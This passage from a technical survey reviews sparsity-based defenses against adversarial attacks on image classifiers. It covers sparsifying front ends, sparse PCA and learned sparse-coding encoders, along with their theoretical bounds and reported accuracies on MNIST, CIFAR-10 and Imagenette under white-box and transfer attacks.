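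A thermometer code with 255 thresholds, one between every two adjacent pixel levels, preserves each pixel value exactly, so the encoding itself should not lower clean accuracy. It also does not remove any of the perturbation, because changing a pixel by one level flips a bit. An encoded network can compute the same function of the pixels as an undefended one, in which case it has the same adversarial examples, so any robustness must come from the weights it learns.

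## Why a sparse representation limits an L-infinity perturbation

An encoding that treats each pixel value separately cannot remove every small change, because some values always lie near a boundary between codes. A front end that processes many pixels together can instead keep only the few large patterns that describe most of the structure in a picture. An L-infinity attack makes a small change to every pixel, so keeping only those patterns should remove most of the perturbation.

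### Sparsity in a basis

A basis for images with N pixel values is a set of N fixed patterns, ψ_1 to ψ_N, each the size of the image. Adding these patterns in the right amounts can produce any such image. In an orthonormal basis, every pattern has an L2 norm of 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The amount of pattern k in an image x, called the coefficient of that pattern, is then ψ_k·x. An image is K-sparse in the basis if at most K of its coefficients are nonzero.

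The choice of basis matters. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG uses, represents each block of pixels as a sum of waves that span the whole block. Wavelets are short ripples of several sizes, each covering only one area of the image.

In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) place a front end before a linear classifier. The front end computes all N coefficients of the image, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image. An image with at most K nonzero coefficients passes through unchanged.

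Take an image of four pixels and this basis:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the overall brightness
- (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the left half against the right half
- (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), the difference within the left pair
- (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71), the difference within the right pair

The image (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has coefficients 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, so it is 2-sparse. The front end keeps the two largest coefficients, which replaces each pair of pixels with its average. Suppose the classifier's weights are (3, −1, 1, 2) and the budget is 0.05. Without the front end, the worst perturbation, (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, 0.05), shifts the score by 0.35. The front end averages it to (0, 0, 0.05, 0.05), which shifts the score by only 0.15. An attacker who knows the front end raises all four pixels by 0.05 instead. Averaging doesn't change this perturbation, so the score shifts by 0.25.

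### Where the factor K/N comes from

Without a front end, the attacker can shift a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁, or about εμN if the N weights have an average absolute size of μ (mu). Now suppose that the front end keeps the same K coefficients for the attacked image as for the original. The classifier then receives only the part of the perturbation that the K kept patterns make up. If the attacker ignores the front end and still uses ε·sign(w), the score shifts by

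ε × | Σ_{k kept} (ψ_k·sign(w)) (ψ_k·w) |.

Over all N patterns, this sum would equal ‖w‖₁. The front end lets through only K of its N terms.

Marzi and colleagues calculate the average size of a term by treating the weights as independent random numbers with a mean and median of zero. When a term is multiplied out, the products of one weight's sign and a different weight's value average zero. The other products pair a weight with its own sign, which gives the weight's absolute value times the square of the pattern's entry for that pixel. These squares add up to 1, so each term averages μ, the mean absolute value of a weight. The K kept terms together shift the score by about εμK, which is K/N of the undefended shift.

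This is an average, and it becomes exact only as K grows. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so keeping 2% of the coefficients gives a K of about 16. For normally distributed weights, the paper's bound on the variance then allows typical deviations of up to 40% from the average. Training also makes weights less random than the proof assumes, so a classifier trained on sparse images may depend on the kept patterns more than one with random weights would.

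An attacker who knows the front end needs only the part of the weights that the kept patterns make up, P(w) = Σ_{k kept} (ψ_k·w) ψ_k. The best perturbation is ε·sign(P(w)), and it shifts the score by

ε‖P(w)‖₁ ≤ ε Σ_{k kept} |ψ_k·w| × ‖ψ_k‖₁.

The two sides are equal when the kept patterns do not overlap. The typical size of ψ_k·w does not grow with the image, so the bound depends mainly on the L1 norms of the patterns. A pattern with equal weight on 16 pixels has an L1 norm of 4, and one with equal weight on all 784 pixels has 28. If the front end keeps 16 patterns of 16 pixels each and the weights follow a bell curve, the informed attacker gets at most about 8% of the undefended shift, compared with 2% for an attacker who ignores the front end. Marzi and colleagues therefore expect wavelets to work better than the DCT. They prove that if the L1 norms grow no faster than log N, the informed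 attacker's shift is at most K/N times the undefended shift, multiplied by a power of log N.

### The condition on the kept coefficients

Both results require that the attack does not change which coefficients the front end keeps. Marzi and colleagues prove that this holds if

λ / ε > 2M,

where λ is the size of the smallest kept coefficient and M is the largest L1 norm of any pattern. An L-infinity perturbation can change a coefficient by at most εM. The smallest kept coefficient can therefore fall to λ − εM, and a discarded coefficient can rise from zero to εM. The order is safe as long as the first number is larger than the second.

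A pattern that raises some pixels and lowers others by equal amounts meets the condition only when its strength in the image is more than twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, it must raise and lower pixels by more than 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Ink strokes on blank paper easily meet this condition, but the texture of fur or grass often does not.

The condition also assumes that the discarded coefficients are exactly zero. If the largest of them has size c, the gap λ − c must exceed 2εM. In most photographs, the coefficients shrink gradually, so the smallest kept one and the largest discarded one are nearly equal, and a tiny perturbation can swap them. The swap removes one pattern of size λ from the rebuilt image and adds another, which can change a coefficient by more than the perturbation could directly. Rounding pixel values has the same weakness near the thresholds where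 the rounded value changes. Keeping fewer coefficients makes λ larger, but it also distorts the clean image more.

### Telling 3s from 7s

Marzi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST with a linear support vector machine, which is trained to separate two classes by a wide margin. They used a wavelet basis, retrained the classifier on sparse images and found that keeping 2% of the coefficients worked best. Their perturbation budget of 0.25 applies to pixels scaled from −1 to 1, so it equals 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, half the budget that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same two digits.

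| Attacker | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with 2% of coefficients kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
| Knows the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

Clean accuracy did not drop, and the informed attacker reduced accuracy more than the attacker who ignores the front end, as the theory predicts. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with another wavelet and a budget of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. Accuracy with the front end was 98.37% against the attacker who ignores it and 95.37% against the informed attacker, compared with 0.25% for the classifier without it.

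The 94.62% is an upper estimate because the formula for the informed attack is optimal only if the kept coefficients stay the same. When the front end kept a larger share of the coefficients, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, which suggests it was not optimal. Marzi and colleagues explain that the informed attack targeted the wrong set of patterns.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore built an attack that recomputes which coefficients are kept from the attacked image at every step. It did more damage when the front end kept many coefficients or the budget was large. At the small settings in the table, most images kept roughly the same coefficients under attack, so the improved attack should matter less there. It accounts for changes in which coefficients are kept but does not try to cause them.

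### Neural networks

The argument for a linear classifier holds only approximately for a network. It applies directly only while the perturbation stays inside one linear region, where no unit switches on or off. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues split the effect of an attack into a linear part, which the front end reduces as before, and a part caused by units switching. They prove that the share of units switched by very small steps goes to zero as the image grows. But a full attack takes many steps, and one that starts from random points can switch many units at once.

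They tested a four-layer network on all ten MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.2 and 3.5% of the coefficients kept. The front end lowered clean accuracy from 99.31% to 98.97%. Iterative attacks that ran once left accuracy between 73% and 75%, but PGD with 100 random restarts reduced it to 61.04%, compared with 5.12% without the front end. They tried three ways of computing gradients through the front end, including BPDA with the identity function, and reported the result from the most damaging one for each attack. An earlier workshop paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), reported 84.04% for a similar network at a larger budget of 0.25, using weaker attacks.

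The front end clearly helps, but it is much weaker than adversarial training, which kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST at the larger budget of 0.3 in tests by Mądry and colleagues.

The remaining perturbation is one reason for this gap. *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by part of the same group, points out that a perturbation can pass through the defense on top of any large coefficient, so sparsity "can only be a part of the solution". Bakiskan and colleagues trained a front end to push its outputs into well-separated clusters, then rounded each output to its cluster. If the gaps between clusters are wide enough, rounding removes the perturbation completely.

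The clusters were imperfect in practice. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, this front end kept 70.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 86.7% for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, the front end kept 44.5%, compared with 74.1% for adversarial training, although its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Bakiskan and colleagues left CIFAR and ImageNet as open problems.

### Sparse principal component analysis

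Sparsity can also apply to the patterns themselves. Principal component analysis (PCA) learns a small number of patterns, called components, that capture as much of the variation among the training images as possible. An ordinary component usually involves every pixel, while sparse PCA restricts each component to a few pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares PCA and sparse PCA as front ends for classifiers. Both methods use the same components for every image, so an attacker cannot change which coefficients are kept.

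For a linear classifier on top of the components, Steunou and colleagues give an exact certificate. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the components, u the classifier's weights on their coefficients and b a constant. The score is u·(Wx) + b, so the combined weights on the pixels are Wᵀu. The margin m is the score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. If

m > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁,

no permitted perturbation changes the label. This is the test for a linear classifier from the first section, applied to the combined weights. With more than two classes, the same test must hold against every wrong label.

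Sparse components help by keeping ‖Wᵀu‖₁ small. On MNIST, Steunou and colleagues kept 39 of the 784 entries in each component, about 5%. A component with an L2 norm of 1 then has an L1 norm of at most 6.2, while one that uses every pixel can reach 28. The certificate improves only if the margin shrinks proportionally less than ‖Wᵀu‖₁, which the theory does not guarantee. Steunou and colleagues report that margins stayed competitive.

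Their experiments used a small nonlinear network on top of 100 to 200 components, so the exact certificate does not apply. For such networks, they prove only a looser limit on how far the output can move. On MNIST, under the one-step attack at a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA and stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, it was close to guessing with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. The gap was larger under 40-step PGD and smaller under Square Attack. Both front ends are linear and have exact gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the difference.

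The second task was to distinguish airplanes from frogs in grayscale CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. Sparse PCA again lost accuracy more slowly, though accuracy was lower overall. More components raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robustness, especially with ordinary PCA.

These tasks are too easy to show how the method would perform on ten-class CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on two classes, and airplanes and frogs still look different without color and fine detail. The comparison also leaves out adversarial training.

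### Natural images

Photographs are less sparse than digits. *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015) calls photographs in a wavelet basis compressible rather than truly sparse, because they have a few large coefficients and a long tail of small ones that contain fine detail.

*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) rebuilt MNIST digits from 40 of 784 DCT coefficients, but in one CIFAR-10 test it used 500 of 1,024 per color channel. By the K/N argument, keeping 500 of 1,024 would only about halve the effect of an attacker who ignores the front end. The defense improved accuracy less against L-infinity attacks than against attacks that change a few pixels or have a small L2 norm.

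They also prove an upper bound on the error of the reconstructed image under L-infinity attacks. With 500 coefficients and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the bound on the L2 error is about 135, but the L2 norm of a whole color channel cannot exceed 32. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for natural images at this budget.

*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) obtains certified L-infinity guarantees on CIFAR-10 from an L2 guarantee. It divides the L2 guarantee by the largest possible ratio of a perturbation's L2 norm after projection onto fewer patterns to its L-infinity norm before projection. However, the resulting guarantees apply to bounded changes in the DCT coefficients, not in the pixels.

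A basis learned from the images can describe them with fewer patterns. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) uses learned dictionaries, which can contain more patterns than the image has pixels. It measures the encoder gap, which is how far the unused patterns are from entering an image's description. A large gap, like the condition on λ, prevents a small perturbation from bringing in new patterns.

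The gap was positive on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A stronger penalty on using patterns widened it, but can also make the description less accurate and so raise the classifier's error. The certificate covers only L2 perturbations, and an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an L2 norm more than three times the customary L2 budget.

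## A sparse coding front end trained on clean images

The polarizing front end in the previous section, which rounds its outputs to a few levels, works poorly on photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Bakiskan (2022), in *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, explains that the patches in such photographs vary so much that most outputs fall near a rounding threshold, where a small change can alter the rounded value.

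The same group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then tried a learned dictionary. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Can Bakiskan, Metehan Cekic, Ahmet Dundar Sezer and Upamanyu Madhow, 2020) describes a system that combines the dictionary with drastic rounding and some randomness, and is trained only on clean images. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021), by the same four researchers, leaves out the randomness. Because training needs no attacks, learning the dictionary takes only about 12 minutes on a 40-core computer, and training the rest takes under three hours on one GPU.

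### Learning 500 atoms

The researchers cut each CIFAR-10 training image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Neighboring patches start two pixels apart, so an image yields 15 × 15 = 225 overlapping patches. Each patch is a list of 48 numbers, three color values for each of 16 pixels. The researchers then look for 500 small patterns, called atoms, that can describe all these patches with only a few atoms at a time. If x is a patch, D is the table whose columns are the atoms, and α (alpha) is the list of 500 coefficients for that patch, the search minimizes

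Σ ( ½‖x − Dα‖₂² + λ‖α‖₁ )

over D and every α. The sum runs over all patches of all training images, and every atom must have an L2 norm of 1.

The first term is the squared error between the patch and its description, Dα. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a weight λ, which is 1 for CIFAR-10. Without the condition on the atoms' norms, enlarging the atoms and shrinking the coefficients could make the second term arbitrarily small.

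The second term favors descriptions that use few atoms. Suppose each patch has two pixels and the three atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The patch (0.5, 0.5) equals half of the first atom plus half of the second, but it also equals 0.71 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the absolute coefficients add up to 1 with two atoms and 0.71 with one, so the second term favors the description with one atom.

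The dictionary is overcomplete because it has 500 atoms, while each patch has only 48 values. A basis, such as the wavelets in the previous section, would have exactly 48 patterns and allow only one description of each patch. The overcomplete dictionary allows many, and the penalty selects a sparse one. No algorithm is guaranteed to find the best D and α together, because the joint problem is not convex. The problem is convex in either one when the other is fixed, so a standard algorithm improves them in turn for 1,000 iterations, without using labels.

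### From patches to signs

After this the dictionary stays fixed. The front end encodes every patch of a new image in four steps:

1. Compute 500 coefficients, one for each atom, as c_l = d_l·x, where d_l is atom number l.
2. Keep the T coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero (top-T selection).
3. Set to zero every remaining coefficient whose absolute value is below β·ε·‖d_l‖₁, where ε is the L-infinity budget and β is 3.
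4. Replace each survivor with its sign, multiplied by the fixed number ‖d_l‖₁.

The last two steps together are called ternary quantization, because each entry ends up at one of three levels: negative, zero or positive. The multiplication by ‖d_l‖₁ is optional, since later layers can learn such weights.

The encoder never solves the minimization problem again. Its first step is a plain multiplication, so each coefficient depends on only one atom and an attacker's effect on it is easy to bound. The drawback is that the kept coefficients may not describe the patch well, and several may belong to similar atoms. The researchers accept this because they want to classify the image, not reconstruct it.

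The whole image becomes a grid of 15 × 15 × 500 entries. With T = 15, at most 3,375 of these 112,500 entries are nonzero. A small three-layer decoder turns the grid into an array the size of the original image, and an ordinary ResNet-32 classifies it. The decoder and classifier train together on clean images and their labels, so the decoder's output need not look like the input.

Earlier sparsifying front ends, such as the one by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, passed on the values of the large coefficients, so roughly K/N of a perturbation's effect remained. Keeping only the signs removes this remaining effect. The dictionary also helps because a fraction of its 500 atoms produce large coefficients for a typical patch, and these are harder to push across a threshold. The first-layer filters of an ordinary network mostly produce values near zero.

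### Which signs an attacker can change

An L-infinity attacker can change coefficient l by at most ε‖d_l‖₁. If we measure each coefficient in units of this amount, the attacker can change it by at most 1, and the threshold is 3.

| Clean coefficient | Clean sign | Range under attack | Possible signs under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | + | 4.0 to 6.0 | + |
| 3.4 | + | 2.4 to 4.4 | + or 0 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 0 or + |
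| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 |
| −3.2 | − | −4.2 to −2.2 | − or 0 |

Through the threshold alone, the attacker can switch on or off only coefficients between 2 and 4 in absolute value. Turning a plus into a minus would require moving a coefficient from 3 to −3, six times as far as the attacker can move it. Bakiskan and colleagues require β to be greater than 1 for this guarantee, but any β above 0.5 would be enough. A β above 1 also ensures that a coefficient of zero stays zero. Raising β further moves the vulnerable band outward, away from the many small coefficients, but the band remains two units wide. It also sets every coefficient to zero in patches that contain only faint patterns.

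The threshold is high in terms of pixel values. A coefficient divided by its atom's L1 norm is a weighted average of the pixel values, with a minus sign wherever the atom is negative. At a budget of 8/255, this average must reach 24 on the 0–255 scale to pass the threshold. If an atom compares one half of a patch with the other, the halves must differ by 48 on average. Strong edges pass easily, but much of the texture in fur, grass and skin doesn't.

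The attacker may also be able to change which atoms top-T selection keeps. Suppose T is 1 and two atoms with equal L1 norms have coefficients of 6.0 and 5.5. Both are safely above the band, but the attacker may be able to lower the first to 5.2 and raise the second to 5.8, which changes the selected atom. Any two coefficients less than two units apart are candidates for such a swap. In practice the attacker has less freedom, because one perturbation of 48 values must move all 500 coefficients at once and most pixels belong to four patches. Experiments are needed to measure how much less.

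### The 2020 version and its transfer attack

The 2020 front end keeps the top 50 coefficients of each patch, then randomly drops each with 95% probability in both training and testing. This leaves an average of 2.5 coefficients per patch before thresholding. If an attacker pushes a new atom into the top 50, that atom has only a 5% chance of surviving the random drop in any one run. The decoder and classifier also learn to handle missing atoms. The system encodes each image ten times and averages the predicted probabilities, which recovers up to five points of clean accuracy.

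Bakiskan and colleagues attacked this system at 8/255 using PGD with 40 random draws per step (EOT). The sign function has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with either the identity or a smooth curve with two rounded steps, as in BPDA. They also tested adversarial examples computed on other networks.

| Attack on the 2020 front end | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.06% |
| White-box, identity in place of the sign function | 63.72% |
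| White-box, smooth curve in place of the sign function | 61.28% |
| Examples from an adversarially trained classifier without the front end | 57.76% |
| Examples from a copy with a different decoder | 39.53% |

The strongest attack used a second system with the same encoder, a decoder trained to reconstruct the original image, and a new classifier trained on the reconstructions. Because the reconstructions are close to the input, an attacker can treat the whole front end as the identity and take gradients from the classifier alone. The attack computed adversarial examples on this copy and then applied them to the real defense.

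Athalye and colleagues list a transferred attack that beats a white-box attack as a warning sign of gradient masking. Here, even examples from the adversarially trained classifier, made without knowledge of the front end, reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack did. The 61.28% is therefore weak evidence of the defense's robustness, and 39.53% is the figure to use.

The researchers suggest that a reconstruction guides the attacker better because an attack succeeds only by changing which atoms reach the top T. To support this, they estimate how many patches end up with at least one atom that the clean image would not have produced. For example, if an attack brings ten new atoms into a patch's top 50, all ten drop out with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the patch is corrupted in about 40% of runs. The transfer attack corrupted a larger share of patches than the white-box attack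 did.

Giving the transfer attack more steps, random draws or restarts hardly changed the result. Accuracy was 38.93% with 100 steps instead of 20, 39.25% with 100 random draws instead of 40, and 39.38% with ten restarts. But an attack that has converged on one network may not be the best attack on another. When the researchers attacked the copy with the reconstructing decoder directly, its accuracy fell to 30.01%. The real defense may have scored about nine points higher because its decoder is better, or only because nobody had equally good gradients for attacking it.

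The result was respectable compared with adversarial training. With the same ResNet-32, ordinary adversarial training reached 79.41% clean accuracy and 42.05% under attack, TRADES 75.17% and 45.79%, and a one-step method with a random start 80.86% and 42.42%. In the conference version of the paper, *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues describe their front end as "a little worse" than these.

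### Which parts do the work

The 2020 paper includes tests in which the researchers removed one part of the encoder at a time and retrained the decoder and classifier.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without thresholds and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without dropout | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
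| Without top-T selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

Ternary quantization adds little robustness, even though it is the part with a mathematical guarantee. Without it, the lowest accuracy under attack falls from 39.53% to 37.95%, and clean accuracy rises by about the same amount. Accuracy under the white-box attack changes much more, from 61.28% with quantization to 38.48% without. The white-box and transfer attacks give nearly the same accuracy once quantization is removed, which suggests that quantization did much more to hide the gradient than to remove adversarial examples. This similarity is also the best evidence that part of the robustness is real, since the unquantized variant has no staircase function to obscure the gradient.

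Top-T selection matters most. Without it, accuracy under the stronger attack falls to 23.35%, and clean accuracy also drops, since random dropout then keeps about 25 of all 500 coefficients, most of them unimportant. Dropout adds about five points of robust accuracy. The results without dropout clearly show masking, since the white-box attack lowered accuracy by only 0.32 points while the transfer attack lowered it by 42.

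Sparsity learned in the usual way did not help. An autoencoder that keeps 50 of 500 channels, with filters learned from labels and no dictionary, had 91.33% clean accuracy and 0.06% accuracy under the white-box attack. Blurring the input by about as much as the front end does gave 91.59% and 0.00%.

They also varied T together with the dropout probability.

| T | Dropout probability | Average number kept per patch | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
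|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 2.5 | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| 10 | 75% | 2.5 | 84.78% | 64.14% | 36.40% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 85.26% | 67.70% | 38.63% |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 81.48% | 65.82% | 39.42% |

The researchers chose T = 50 because it had the highest accuracy under the strongest attack, but its 0.11-point lead over T = 1 could easily be due to chance. With T = 5, the front end loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy but gains more than five points of clean accuracy, which is arguably a better tradeoff.

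The setting with T = 1 uses no randomness and describes each patch by at most one atom and its sign. Each patch therefore has 1,001 possible descriptions, or about 10 bits, so a whole image takes about 2,250 bits instead of the 24,576 in the original file format. Even with so little information, a classifier labels 81% of the test images correctly. The results for this setting also suggest that discarding information cannot raise robust accuracy much above 40%.

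### The 2021 version

The 2021 front end has no dropout and keeps up to 15 coefficients per patch. The researchers also improved the white-box attack. The 2020 attack sent gradients back only through the top T coefficients, so it couldn't detect when promoting an atom ranked just below them might help. The new attack sends gradients through the top 30, while the defense still keeps 15.

They tuned the attack on front ends with different values of T. They started with ten restarts of 40 steps each, then tried a single run of 1,000 smaller steps, 100 restarts, the wider gradient, and 100 restarts with the wider gradient. The results below use 100 restarts and, for the front end, the wider gradient and a smooth substitute for the sign function. The attack uses a different loss in each of the two L-infinity rows.

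| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Undefended | Adversarial training | TRADES | Front end, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.66% | 79.41% | 75.17% | 85.45% |
| L-infinity 8/255, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 43.27% | 45.79% | 37.33% |
| L-infinity 8/255, margin loss | 0.00% | 42.03% | 42.87% | 37.35% |
| L2 budget 0.6 | 0.00% | 52.09% | 51.35% | 60.47% |
| L1 budget 30 | 0.00% | 19.98% | 21.15% | 47.13% |

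Using the lower L-infinity accuracy for each network, the front end is 4.7 points less robust than adversarial training and 5.5 points less robust than TRADES. Its clean accuracy is 6.0 points higher than adversarial training's and 10.3 points higher than TRADES's, but 7.2 points lower than the undefended network's. The front end therefore strikes a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness, but does not remove the trade-off. Bakiskan attributes the loss of clean accuracy to a single drastic encoding step that destroys information.

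The baselines are also rather weak. The researchers chose ResNet-32, a small network, to limit the computation needed for the attacks. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, ordinary adversarial training gave a ResNet-18 higher clean and robust accuracy than it gives the ResNet-32 here. The front end might also do better with a larger classifier, but nobody has reported results for one.

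The front end leads clearly on the two budgets it was not designed for. An L1 budget limits the sum of all changes, and a budget of 30 is enough to move 30 of the 3,072 values from one end of the scale to the other. An attacker who does this changes at most 120 of the 225 patches and leaves the codes of the others unchanged. The guarantee against flipped signs does not apply to the changed patches, since it assumes that every pixel changes only slightly, but the damage is limited because even a huge change can only alter some signs.

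Bakiskan similarly argues that performance is even because every kind of attack has to act through changes between zero and ±1 in the code, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation. Both baselines were trained only against L-infinity attacks, which favors the front end in the L1 and L2 tests. A baseline trained on L1 or L2 perturbations would be a fairer comparison there.

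### Larger images

The 2020 paper also covers Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images, cropped to 160 by 160 pixels. The researchers used 8 by 8 pixel patches, 1,000 atoms and a larger classifier, EfficientNet-B0, and returned to the random encoder.

| Accuracy on Imagenette | Undefended | Adversarial training | TRADES | Front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
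| Clean images | 89.35% | 80.97% | 80.08% | 79.36% |
| L-infinity 2/255 | 11.44% | 75.31% | 75.67% | 76.03% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 0.28% | 68.81% | 70.75% | 72.81% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 0.00% | 53.32% | 59.46% | 65.45% |

Here the front end is the most robust at every budget, by less than a point at 2/255 and by six points at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower than the others'. A patch covers a much smaller part of a larger picture (1/400 of the area, against 1/64 on CIFAR-10), and Bakiskan conjectures that patches therefore vary less and a few atoms describe them better. If so, the approach should work best on large photographs.

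Other explanations are at least as likely. Adversarial training needs many images, and Imagenette has fewer than a fifth as many as CIFAR-10, a handicap the researchers mention. The front end's figures again come from the transfer attack, which may be weaker when the two decoders can differ more. The paper reports longer runs of that attack on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette, and it reports no results on the full ImageNet.

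### Tests that are still missing

The 2021 evaluation includes several of the recommended checks for masking. Accuracy falls to zero when the budget is large enough, and averaging the gradient over many nearby points does not make the attack much stronger. The evaluation also includes attacks that use only the system's outputs, as well as attacks with examples transferred from several other networks.

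Neither the 2021 tables nor the dissertation, which reprints them, gives a result for the front end with T = 15 under the most damaging attack of 2020, a transfer attack. On the 2020 encoders without dropout, that attack left 34.68% accuracy with T = 50 and 39.42% with T = 1, while the white-box attack left 76.61% and 65.82%. The new white-box attack leaves 37.33%, in the same range as the transfer results, so the better gradients probably closed most of the gap. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks could still give a lower figure. How much lower depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same images, which nobody has reported.

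There is no AutoAttack result either, and a standard run would not be conclusive, because only Square Attack would work normally with the sign function. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show that AutoAttack can be badly wrong even when the front end is smooth throughout. They placed a small denoising network before a frozen classifier and trained it against PGD for at most one epoch, at a tiny learning rate. Clean accuracy stayed the same, and a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points. A variant of BPDA broke these models almost every time.

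Square Attack was partly effective against single models, so Boytsov and colleagues defeated it by picking one of three such models at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained classifier behind each front end, the three-model ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. They built these models to expose AutoAttack's weakness, and the sparse front end is a different design, but a high AutoAttack score for it would still be weak evidence of robustness without an adaptive attack.

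No independent group appears to have re-evaluated the front end, so its best published figure rests on attacks by its own designers. Teti's *LCANets* reports attacks with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer, but that layer has a different design, in which units compete to represent the image. The front end's designers tried harder to break it than most do, and in 2020 they published an attack that lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points. Their testing was good by the standards of 2018 and 2020, but Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses whose designers had mostly tried adaptive attacks too, so the 37.33% is best read as an upper limit.

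### Spreading sparsity over several layers

Bakiskan's dissertation next describes a design that does not rely on a single encoding step. In experiments that retrained some layers of a network normally and others adversarially, the early layers mattered most for robustness. Bakiskan and Cekic therefore rebuilt the first six blocks of a VGG-16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers followed by a classifier, so that only a few units respond at each position, and these respond strongly. Each block divides a unit's response by the average response at that position, so strong responses suppress weak ones, and then keeps only the top 20% in each channel. An extra training term, loosely modeled on learning in the brain, raises the strongest tenth of the responses at each position and lowers the rest.

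Training again used only clean images. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.3%, and accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 rose from 10.4% to 21.5%. The researchers checked the gain with AutoAttack and ordinary gradient attacks. Every part of the design contributed, and accuracy under attack grew with each block they converted. But 2/255 is a quarter of the usual budget, and adversarially trained networks can keep around 80% accuracy at 2/255. The design did better on ordinary image damage such as noise, fog and blur, where its mean accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 53.0% for the undefended network and 63.1% for an adversarially trained one. Bakiskan concludes that these structural defenses "approach but do not exceed" the robustness of adversarial training.

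Recent work on sparse layers trained with clean images focuses more on such damage and less on attacks. *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 with layers that approximately solve the sparse coding problem for each input, using two steps of an iterative algorithm. The network also learns the penalty λ for every layer, which earlier designs set by hand.

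Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.54% for the ordinary network to 96.18% with one sparse layer and 97.65% with sparse layers throughout, so a sparse representation need not lower clean accuracy. Average accuracy across five severity levels of Gaussian noise rose from 44.43% to 53.98%, and reached 68.34% after the researchers readjusted λ on 100 unlabeled noisy images.

Qin and colleagues do not report accuracy under an L-infinity attack, and accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to it. Their layers shrink every coefficient by a fixed amount and set the small ones to zero, so any change to a coefficient well above the threshold passes through at full size. The layers lack the feature that Bakiskan and colleagues added to prevent this.

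## Sparse layers combined with adversarial training

The sparse designs in the previous section learn only from clean images, and none of them matches adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Several groups have therefore combined sparsity with adversarial training. Some put a sparse layer at the network's input, some replaced units throughout the network before training, and one added a sparsifying step to already trained networks. One combination has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in Bunzel's survey of CIFAR-10 models, and another left an adversarially trained network with almost no robustness.

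### The locally competitive algorithm

The front end in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* computes each coefficient with one multiplication and keeps up to 15 of the largest in each patch. Similar atoms get similar coefficients, so several of the 15 can represent nearly the same pattern. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) makes the atoms compete, and solves the sparse coding problem itself, with its penalty λ on the coefficients, for every new input. Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019), in *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, describe it as a network with one unit per atom, loosely modeled on neurons in the visual system.

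Unit l has an atom d_l, an internal state u_l that starts at zero, and an output a_l. The algorithm repeats one update with a small step size η:

u_l ← u_l + η × ( d_l·x − u_l − Σ_{m≠l} (d_l·d_m) a_m )

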